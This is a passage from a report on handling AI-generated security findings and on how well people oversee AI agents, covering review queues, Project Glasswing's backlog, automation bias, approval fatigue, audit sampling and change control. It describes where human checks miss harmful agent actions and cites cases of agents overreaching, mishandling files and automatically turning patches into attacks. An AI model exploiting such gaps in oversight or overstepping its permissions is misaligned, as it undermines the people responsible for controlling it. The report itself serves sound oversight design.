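| 99% | 99 | 19 hours 48 minutes |

A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time instead of 80% gets through 19% more work, but cases wait almost five times as long. At 80%, the reviewer can clear a burst of cases in the next quiet spell, but at 95% the quiet spells are so short that another burst usually arrives first.

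Cases wait much less when a team shares one queue than when a single reviewer handles them, because a case waits only when everyone is busy. In the same model, 14 reviewers who are busy 95% of the time would start the average case after about 15 minutes. But if one is ill, the other 13 have only 78 hours for 80 hours of work, and the backlog grows again. Sharing works only if any reviewer can judge any case. If only one engineer understands the firewall, firewall changes go into a separate queue and the waits in the table apply. Real alerts tend to arrive in bursts during an attack, when waiting does the most damage.

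### The queues in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has the same problem on a much larger scale. In that project, outside security firms check the flaws that Claude models report in open-source software.

The models had produced 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities by late May 2026, and the firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviews.

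Over those 164 days, the models produced about 91 candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without that review, some at the maintainers' request. At 27 a day, the firms would need almost three years to check the roughly 28,400 candidates that remain, even if Claude found nothing more. Those candidates are probably less serious on average, since the firms prioritize the ones rated high or critical.

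Many findings are also held up after review. The firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but reports on only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Some of the others duplicate known issues, and Anthropic says limited capacity has held back many more.

Reported flaws then wait for maintainers to patch them. By May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November, they had received 5,087 reports by both routes and had patched 629 of the flaws, or 12%. The share patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

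### Two counts of the fixes

Anthropic's dashboard shows totals, while its ledger lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. The two show very different numbers of fixes.

| | Late May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The ledger figures come from VulnCheck, Garrity's employer. In September, Garrity counted 2,736 findings in the ledger and pointed out that its 202 fixes didn't match the dashboard's 421. His November update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reported that the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries but showed only 15 more fixes.

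The likely reason is timing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the dashboard counts a patch once it has landed, but the ledger withholds a finding's project and identifier until its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks later. Until then, the ledger may show a patched flaw only as disclosed.

The number of reports supports this explanation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists 4,866 ledger entries that maintainers had received but not fixed. Adding the 217 fixed entries gives 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the records differ only in how many of the reports maintainers received are counted as patched. Anthropic doesn't say when an entry changes to fixed, so slow updates could also account for part of the gap. VulnCheck's own search of public records found 442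 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that it credits to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low.

### How sceptics read the figures

In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that something about the data seemed fishy, and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Garrity calls the November figures a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix, so it gains if customers distrust a rival source of findings, while Anthropic gains if customers believe its models find dangerous flaws.

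Some of Garrity's comparisons are unfair to Anthropic. He compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, but those findings include every crash or hypothesis the models produced, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The share of reported flaws that have a patch, 12%, is a fairer measure.

Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings. The roughly 1,650 duplicates therefore show that Anthropic reported the same flaws more than once, which wasted maintainers' time. He also takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them, but they aren't evidence of that. Better evidence for his worry is the 18 flaws in his September analysis that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

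He has better reason to question the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged real, which rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. That share includes flaws the maintainers may never fix and duplicates of known issues. The reviewers also started with the findings rated most serious, so the share is weak evidence of how many of the tens of thousands still awaiting review are real.

VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%. That share isn't unusually low. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), about 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026, or 0.2%, had reached the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The two lists have different criteria, but few vulnerabilities of any origin are known to have been used in an attack.

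In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. The 90-day period for fixing them had barely begun, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. The first reason has since weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic was still holding some serious reports in November that had passed the 90 days, and was giving their maintainers another 30. Overload remains the best explanation and matters most for anyone planning a similar programme.

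### Severity ratings and the order of review

Inflated severity ratings make it harder for a team that can't review everything to decide what to review first. If Claude rated the 400 daily cases as it did the findings in Garrity's September comparison, with 91.5% high or critical, 366 would look urgent. The team can review 240 a day, so it would leave 126 urgent-looking cases unreviewed each day, with no further way to rank them. If 51.3% were rated high or critical, as in the maintainers' ratings, about 205 would be urgent, and the team could review them all.

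The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most of the findings that maintainers had rated were ones Anthropic had chosen to report first. Across all candidates in May, the model rated 6,202 of 23,019 (27%) high or critical, so its ratings do separate some findings from the rest. The inflation is within this top group, where more than a third of the findings that reviewers had assessed by May didn't merit their rating. A similar share of that scarce expert time therefore probably went on findings that could have waited.

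Garrity suspects that Claude was applying a generic idea of severity and that a prompt written by an expert would do better, which would be easy to test. But a team that plans to review only the top-rated findings still needs to check some of the others, since a dangerous flaw that the model rates low may otherwise go unreviewed indefinitely.

### Backlogs inside companies

Companies with paid engineers patch flaws faster than open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in a single version of Firefox, and that users of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes that speed mainly to companies fixing their own code, with no outside maintainer to wait for.

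But faster fixing hasn't always kept backlogs down. In TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*, the chief executive of HackerOne writes that security teams on its platform halved the time they take to fix a critical vulnerability over the past year, while their backlog of unresolved critical ones grew nearly 29-fold. Both can be true if flaws arrive faster than teams close them. The fix time may also be flattering, because it covers only flaws that have been fixed, and teams may be fixing the easy ones first. The article doesn't give the backlog's starting size, so the rise could mean a handful of extra flaws per company or hundreds. The article concludes that companies need human researchers to validate findings, and HackerOne makes its money by connecting companies with such researchers.

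Help Net Security's *Automation, AI agents or people?* cites Verizon's 2026 median of 43 days to fully resolve a critical vulnerability. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish a vulnerability's technical details 30 days after its patch becomes available, instead of 45. If Verizon's 43 days start around when a patch comes out, more than half of critical vulnerabilities would still not be fully resolved when attackers could read those details.

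The number of reported flaws is also rising. IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* reports that vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and July 2026, according to Google's threat intelligence group. A team that was busy half the time in January would have no spare time by July if its workload also doubled. Google sells security services, but figures for Microsoft also show an increase. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, including nearly 1,100 that month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025.

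According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic's corporate partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some partners and doesn't include how many vulnerabilities they fixed, so it shows how much work AI can create but not whether companies are keeping up.

### Making each case quicker to judge

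The eight reviewers could handle all 400 cases if each case took 7.2 minutes instead of 12. Rushing them would probably make their reviews worse, but better evidence can save time without that risk. HackerOne's chief executive notes that an AI can take seconds to write a report that an experienced analyst needs hours to dismiss. If a report has to include a working exploit, the analyst can just run it. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says that an engineer has little left to do to confirm a flaw when an exploit is attached.

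The length of reports also affects how many findings people can review. Stenberg found Anthropic's reports on curl far too long, even when the problem was simple. A useful report would open with the claim, the conditions an attacker needs and a command that reproduces the flaw.

Alerts can also contain too little information. ArmorCode, which sells software for managing security findings, polled 200 senior security and technology leaders, and their top worry was a flood of alerts without context. Such an alert may not show which business service depends on the affected machine or who is responsible for it, so the reviewer spends most of the 12 minutes looking that up. Software can fetch both from the company's records before a person opens the case.

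### Duplicates and shared causes

Removing duplicates is the easiest way to cut the number of cases, because every flaw can still be examined. Cloudflare's automated pipeline set aside 39% of its validated findings as duplicates. Removing the same share of the 400 daily cases would leave about 243, almost exactly what the eight reviewers can handle.

Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates only after sending them to maintainers. In October, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports straight to maintainers who had asked for everything. A month later, its count was down to 3,225 because it had stopped including duplicates and some reports it had withdrawn. So roughly a third of the unreviewed reports may have wasted the maintainers' time.

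Merging reports can also hide a flaw, because two crashes in the same function may look like one flaw but have separate causes. A patch for one cause would then leave the other unfixed, even though the ticket is closed. A simple safeguard is to keep every test from the merged reports and run them all against the patch.

Findings that aren't duplicates may still share a root cause. Suppose 60 findings all come from one function that fails to check its input. Reviewing them separately would take 12 hours. Spending 45 minutes on the function and its fix, then two minutes per finding to confirm that it's gone, would take 2 hours 45 minutes. A mistaken diagnosis would affect all 60 findings, so the most experienced person available should review the shared cause.

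The findings have to share a cause, though, not just a similar label. Anthropic's dashboard lists three flaws in wolfSSL, an encryption library, under the same heading for failures to verify that data is authentic. One lets an attacker forge a signature, one skips a check when decrypting a message, and one accepts a check value that has been cut short. They involve different algorithms, so a reviewer who approved a fix for one would have learned little about the other two.

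Releasing many fixes together also means fewer approvals, and one Windows update may contain dozens of fixes. But if one causes trouble, administrators may have to remove the whole update and lose all its security fixes. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes how April's update could make some Windows servers that manage logins restart repeatedly, and Microsoft had to issue emergency repairs. Finished fixes also have to wait for the rest of the batch. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used tool for logging in to remote machines, now release fixes more often instead of batching them, because other researchers keep rediscovering flaws that AI tools have found.

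### Reviewing only the exceptions

In exception review, software handles cases that fit a known pattern and people review the rest. Rob Chapman, an engineer at ArmorCode, would give repeatable, low-risk work to fixed automation and investigation to AI agents, and leave decisions such as accepting a known risk to people. He would also check the cases that reach people for ones that software could handle next time. If three-quarters of the 400 daily cases were routine, the reviewers would have 100 left, or 20 hours of work.

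When people review only exceptions, the definition of an exception determines which findings they never see. One popular rule is to start with vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Stephen Boyer of the security company Bitsight told IT Brew that teams can't fix everything and should begin with exploited flaws in systems they run. This rule leaves far fewer flaws to review, but it covers a flaw only after somebody has been attacked. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that a suspected espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual machines, for more than two months before a fix existed. It also describes an operation in which an AI agent turned newly released patches into working attacks with no human involved. The list of known exploited flaws is a good place to start, but other flaws may join it within days.

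Exception rules also miss mistakes that look routine. If the agent wrongly classifies a certain kind of login as harmless, no login of that kind reaches a person. People therefore need to check some routine cases too.

### What a random sample can establish

Checking a random sample of the agent's actions tells a team roughly how often the agent is wrong. Suppose reviewers check n actions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

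(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers check 300 actions and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. One error would raise it to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 checks with no errors. At 12 minutes each, 300 checks take 60 hours and 3,000 take 600 hours, or more than 12 days' work for all eight reviewers.

An error rate below 1% may still be too high. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could make up to 100 mistakes a day and still pass the 300-action audit. The 1% limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 300 actions shows only that the rate is below about 2%.

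A simple random sample can also easily miss rare, dangerous actions. If one action in a thousand touches a critical server, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Teams should therefore review every high-impact action and sample the rest. The agent must not be able to tell which actions people will check. Each new model version needs a new sample.

Sampling finds errors only after they happen, so it suits actions that somebody can still undo. It works well for closed alerts if the evidence still exists when the reviewer looks.

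Two checks of OSS Scanner, the Anthropic service that scanned curl, show why the severity of the sampled findings matters. Testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. According to Help Net Security, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. If those findings were a random sample, the true invalid rate among serious findings could be up to about 5%. curl accepted only five vulnerabilities from its batch of 45 findings, 44 of which the scanner had rated low. The check of serious findings was therefore little guide to the minor ones curl's maintainers would get.

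### Letting capacity set the volume

The eight reviewers can handle at most 240 cases a day, or about 192 if they keep a fifth of their time free. If the AI finds 400 cases a day that deserve a person's attention, the organisation can have it escalate only the 192 most important, which leaves 208 unreviewed but lets the team choose which ones. If the AI escalates all 400, the queue grows, and 160 cases a day go unread even with reviewers working at full capacity. Which cases those are would depend mostly on when they arrived.

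The team loses the chance to catch the real attacks among the 208, about two a day if 1% are real. It also loses the reviewers' verdicts on those cases, which would show how often the AI is wrong about them. Setting aside ten reviews a day for a random sample of the unescalated cases would recover some of that evidence and produce 300 checks in a month. If reviewers find attacks in the sample, the team has a concrete argument for hiring.

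NIST has publicly made such a cut. Its National Vulnerability Database lists every CVE, and its staff used to add details such as severity to most of them. In 2025 they did this for more than 42,000 CVEs but couldn't keep up with the growing number. NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers have exploited, and to software that is critical or that the US government uses. These priorities are sensible, but a hospital that uses an obscure scheduling program may now have to analyse the program's vulnerabilities itself.

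Organisations can also pass the review on to someone else. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is bottlenecked on human capacity, and its OSS Scanner service avoids this by sending findings to maintainers unreviewed. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install security patches written by AI agents before its own engineers have finished checking them. Both arrangements are voluntary and get information or fixes to people sooner. The total work of review doesn't necessarily fall, though, and may rise if a thousand customers each test the same patch. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with their verified serious reports. Even curl, which volunteered, still had 11 of the 41 real bugs found by the scanner open nearly two weeks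 later, and hadn't started on another 23 that Anthropic had sent as ordinary bugs.

Funding can add capacity directly. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for patching open-source software, automating that work, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The credits pay for computing, but someone still has to approve the patches. The designs may relieve reviewers most in the long run, because they prevent flaws that people would otherwise have to review.

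The remaining option is to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic agrees on a workable rate with maintainers before it sends a large batch. This protects the maintainers' time, but the flaws stay in the software longer, and attackers with similar models may find them. Anthropic cites this risk as a reason for shortening its deadlines from 90 days to 30, which gives maintainers less time to fix each batch. A project that can fix two serious flaws a week could clear about 26 in 90 days but only eight or nine in 30, so Anthropic would have to send it fewer at a time or publish some before a fix exists.

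An agent's routine maintenance is easier to slow down. If an agent may propose removing only 20 firewall rules a week, the engineer has time to find out what each one is for, though some unneeded rules stay in place a little longer.

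## How well people review what AI proposes

Slowing an agent down gives people time to check its proposals, but they don't always use that time. Approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer would have refused a bad proposal. A team therefore most needs to know what share of harmful proposals its reviewers stop. Approval records don't show this, because an approved harmful action looks the same as a safe one until something breaks.

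### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured it in a trial at Microsoft in which 167 professional security analysts each classified 25 reported emails as malicious or not. The trial randomly assigned 56 analysts to see an AI agent's verdict and a short justification, 52 to work without AI, and 59 to get the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing an AI was involved.

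The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two to each queue: a malicious email labelled as safe, with a plausible justification taken from a harmless email, and a harmless email labelled as malicious. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right.

The agent's mistakes misled analysts mainly when it labeled a malicious email safe. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who reviewed the same kind of email without AI. When the agent labeled a safe email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed with it, but 48% of those without AI made the same mistake, and the difference could be due to chance.

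Part of the gap arises because analysts without AI were more suspicious of everything. They flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, compared with 14% for analysts who saw its verdicts. In each queue the agent cleared 20 emails, of which 19 were harmless. On those 20, seeing its verdicts led to about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks per queue. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms.

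When the agent judges an email safe, Microsoft's product closes it without showing it to anyone. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong "safe" verdicts caught 54% of those attacks. Reviewing the 20 emails the agent had cleared took them about 36 minutes (the paper labels its times as seconds, but they fit its totals only if they are minutes). That is a little over an hour of work per attack caught, which many organisations would consider worthwhile.

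### Other trials of analysts using AI

Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) describes a study in which 148 people investigated two alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Some used an AI investigation tool from Dropzone AI. The rest used Amazon's and Microsoft's standard tools, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). IT Brief New Zealand reports that the study assigned people to the groups at random, and that Dropzone AI supported the project but, according to the Alliance, did not influence the findings.

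Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 147 security professionals and 149 novices in an earlier pair of Microsoft trials, described in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*. The participants investigated a ransomware attack and an email fraud, and half of them had help from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

| Study | People | Accuracy with AI and without | Speed with AI | When the AI was wrong |
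|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts | 88% and 82% on malicious emails, 86% and 65% on harmless ones, when the agent was right | No clear difference over the whole queue | Missed 46% of attacks, compared with 17% without AI |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 SOC and incident response staff | 97% and 68% on one alert, 85% and 63% on the other | 45% and 61% faster | Not reported |
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals | 9.7 and 9.1 points out of 15 | 23% faster | Not measured |
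| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | 9.7 and 7.2 points out of 15 | 26% faster | Not measured |

These trials are good evidence that AI helps analysts on tasks it handles well. They are much weaker evidence about oversight, because only Bono deliberately gave people wrong answers. The vendors' most impressive figures also need qualification. Bono reports that analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute with the agent, but about 83% of that gain comes from never showing them the emails the agent cleared, and the figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. The gain fell to about three times when the agent was less accurate and the queue contained more attacks.

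In the Copilot trials, professionals who used the assistant wrote incident summaries with 49% more of the key facts. But the grading software had no instruction to look for unsupported claims, so an invented detail would not have lowered the score for facts. When choosing a response to the attack, the professionals were no more accurate with Copilot and took 26% longer, perhaps because it often needed more than 20 seconds to open.

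The Cloud Security Alliance also found that investigations became less thorough from the first alert to the second, by 29% without AI and 16% with it. It attributes the drop to fatigue, but the second alert may have been harder, and two investigations are a very small workload for testing fatigue.

Evidence from a working SOC fits Bono's pattern. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that disagreed outright with analysts on seven tickets, each time calling malicious an alert that the analyst closed as harmless. Only one was a clear AI error, in which the assistant treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's documentation as if it were on the machine. The analysts evidently didn't accept every alarm, but none overruled a "harmless" verdict, either because those verdicts were all correct or because nobody questioned them. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to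 Missed Attacks* (2026) seem aware of the danger of overreliance. They ranked it above AI's tendency to make things up, and worried most about attacks that a trusted model might miss.

### Losing vigilance when errors are rare

People find it hard to keep looking for errors when almost everything they check is fine. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who each completed six programming tasks using an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made a test fail in two others, and had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch in the remaining two. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

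Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that a patch is safe. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

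Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed test, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax, but the numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. The results suggest that a visible failure makes people more attentive only briefly, but the experiment can't establish how quickly the effect fades.

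### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

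Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

The testers were not risking their own code, so engineers on a production system might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish an unflattering result, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

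Fatigue does not fully explain why people miss actions they should block, and asking them less often does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked about every action blocked 60% of those seven. Others first wrote standing rules, such as "ask me before spending money", which cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only 40%.

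The second group approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first. Perhaps they felt protected because they had set the rules. Some of the actions were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so these rates don't apply to dangerous commands. But the result is a reason not to assume that people who get fewer requests will read them more carefully.

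### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most requests are for safe and routine commands, so such high rates don't prove that nobody is checking, though commentators often treat them as proof.

If 2% of proposals are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of all proposals. A reviewer who caught 60% of the harmful ones would approve 98.8%, and one who never looked would approve 100%. So an approval rate of 97% is compatible with excellent review, and a rise from 98% to 99% could mean either that reviewers had stopped checking or that the agent had improved.

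Users may also have shifted from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were more willing to grant a request that matched what they had asked the agent to do. This is a sensible shortcut unless a harmful action also matches what they asked for.

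People's accounts of their own habits are stronger evidence of carelessness. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% did so. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. Warning staff about incidents may therefore do little to improve how well they review actions before approving them.

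### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful, and a reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones. The reviewer stops 12 and approves the other eight. A second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same cases, as is also true of two AI models.

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second misses 40% of the eight harmful actions the first missed, so about three pass. If both miss the same cases, all eight pass.

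Reviewers who never confer can still miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Suppose ten of the 20 harmful proposals are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other ten are hard and each reviewer catches 25%. The average is still 60%, but the second reviewer helps much less than if all 20 were equally hard.

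| Second reviewer | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Errors independent | 3.2 |
| Same cases hard for both | 5.7 |
| Errors coincide completely | 8 |

A second review of the 988 proposals that the first person approved would take almost 200 hours at 12 minutes each. That is about 41 hours for each harmful action stopped if the two reviewers' errors are independent, and about 84 if some proposals are harder to judge than others. Spending that much time is reasonable for changes to a login server but far too much for laptop isolations.

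Adding a second reviewer is also a weak remedy for bad reviewing. If each reviewer caught only 13.6% of harmful proposals, as Anthropic's testers did, about 17 of the 20 harmful proposals would pass one reviewer and about 15 would pass two, even if the reviewers' errors were independent. None of these experiments tested reviewers in pairs, so it is unknown how often both would miss the same proposal. Hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second has recorded one should at least stop the second from copying it.

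### Designs that make review informative

One way to reduce automation bias is to show the evidence before the AI's recommendation. For a suspicious login, an analyst would first see the login records and the user's usual locations, then the verdict. Bono's trial supports this indirectly, since no group saw the evidence first and then the verdict. Analysts who saw only the evidence caught more of the attacks that the agent had cleared, but they also raised more false alarms.

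A stricter version makes reviewers record their own judgement before the AI's appears. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before or while they get help with it. Researchers have tested such methods in other settings, but none of the analyst trials used one. Even without proof that it improves decisions, this step lets a team measure how often analysts abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Because it slows every review, it is best reserved for the actions with the most serious consequences.

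The approval screen can also show the strongest reason against acting. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose listing checks that could disprove the AI's claim, such as confirming where a user signed in, but they have run no experiments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a related idea, a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. A fixed question, such as which services stop if this machine goes offline, at least doesn't depend on the AI detecting its own mistake.

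Permission requests often contain too little information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed existing products and found that most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traced 31 partly to uninformative requests. In one example, the user approves a command to run a setup script without seeing what the script does. In another 80 reports, the users had let the agent act without asking.

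A preview of the exact change would help reviewers more than the command alone. For a firewall rule, it could show the rule before and after the change, along with the traffic it carried over the past year. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without close review, though this may be because careful people do both. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they must at least have read it. Neither finding comes from an experiment on whether previews help people catch more harmful actions.

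To learn how many harmful proposals reviewers catch, a team can plant some that it knows to be wrong, as Bono and Anthropic did. The planted proposals have to look like real ones, and the system has to block the planted actions even if a reviewer approves them. A modest number of planted proposals gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Reviewers may also become more alert than usual when they see more harmful proposals or know that some are tests, which would change the rate being measured.

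There is less evidence that planted cases improve detection. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. Reviewers seem to stay alert only briefly after a visible failure, so a team would probably have to plant cases regularly and promptly tell reviewers which ones they missed.

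Time limits are useful for a different reason: silence should never count as approval. When Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row and there is no user to ask, the program stops. But refusing by default leaves an attacker connected while nobody answers. For an infected laptop, the team could authorise in advance a short isolation that ends unless an analyst extends it. None of the experiments tested time limits, and a visible countdown could make reviewers hurry.

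### Keeping analysts in practice

Reviewers can judge a proposal only if they understand the work behind it. In the silent-defect experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Training SOC analysts to investigate without AI tools would therefore probably improve their reviews more than training them only to operate the tools.

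AI may also remove the practice that builds that skill. After controlling for participants' group, Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors, most likely because junior staff sort phishing reports every day. If an agent takes over the sorting, new analysts will not get that practice. Those who see only what the agent flags may also lose their sense of what ordinary email looks like.

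Few studies have directly measured skill loss in security. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber security agency CISA and partner agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but it covers industrial equipment and offers no data. Dissanayake and colleagues report an anecdote from one interviewee, who described their own coding skills as getting rusty. The worry is reasonable, but nobody knows how fast such skills decline or how much practice would preserve them.

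CISA recommends teaching staff how to check AI output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor, and what to do when the output is wrong. A SOC could similarly have analysts compare the AI's description of a login with the raw records. In the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

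A SOC can keep its analysts in practice by giving each of them a few alerts a week with the AI's verdict hidden. If these are a random sample of the alerts the AI dismissed, reviewing them also helps to find missed attacks. Few dismissed alerts are real attacks, though, so the team should mix in recorded attacks from past incidents. An occasional shift with the AI switched off would test whether the team could still keep up during an outage.

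## Mandatory review of high-impact infrastructure changes

Most teams lack the time and skill to review every change carefully, so it makes sense to require careful review mainly for changes that could take down important systems. Most IT departments already use change control, which requires someone to assess and authorise a change to a production system before anyone makes it. The same process can cover an AI agent that rewrites a firewall rule or removes an administrator's access, though some of the usual change-control shortcuts are unsafe for agents.

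### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Metro State University's *Change Enablement* describes the three usual types of change. It follows ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services.

| Type | What it covers | Who authorises it | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Routine, low-risk work with a documented procedure | Somebody approves the procedure once, in advance | Renewing a website's security certificate |
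| Normal | Work that needs its own assessment, at any level of risk | A designated person or group, depending on the impact | Narrowing a firewall rule that protects a payroll database |
| Emergency | Urgent work to end a major incident or install a critical patch | A designated person, quickly, with a full review afterwards | Closing a server to the internet during an attack |

For high-impact normal changes, a change advisory board may give expert advice. The board usually draws its members from several teams and meets on a schedule. Emory University's *Change Management Process Guidelines* requires more notice and more approvals as impact rises. A low-impact change needs at least a week's notice and one technical approval. A medium-impact change needs two weeks' notice and approval from the change manager and the board. The highest level needs three weeks' notice and approval from a further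 board. Network staff must also review network changes before they reach the board.

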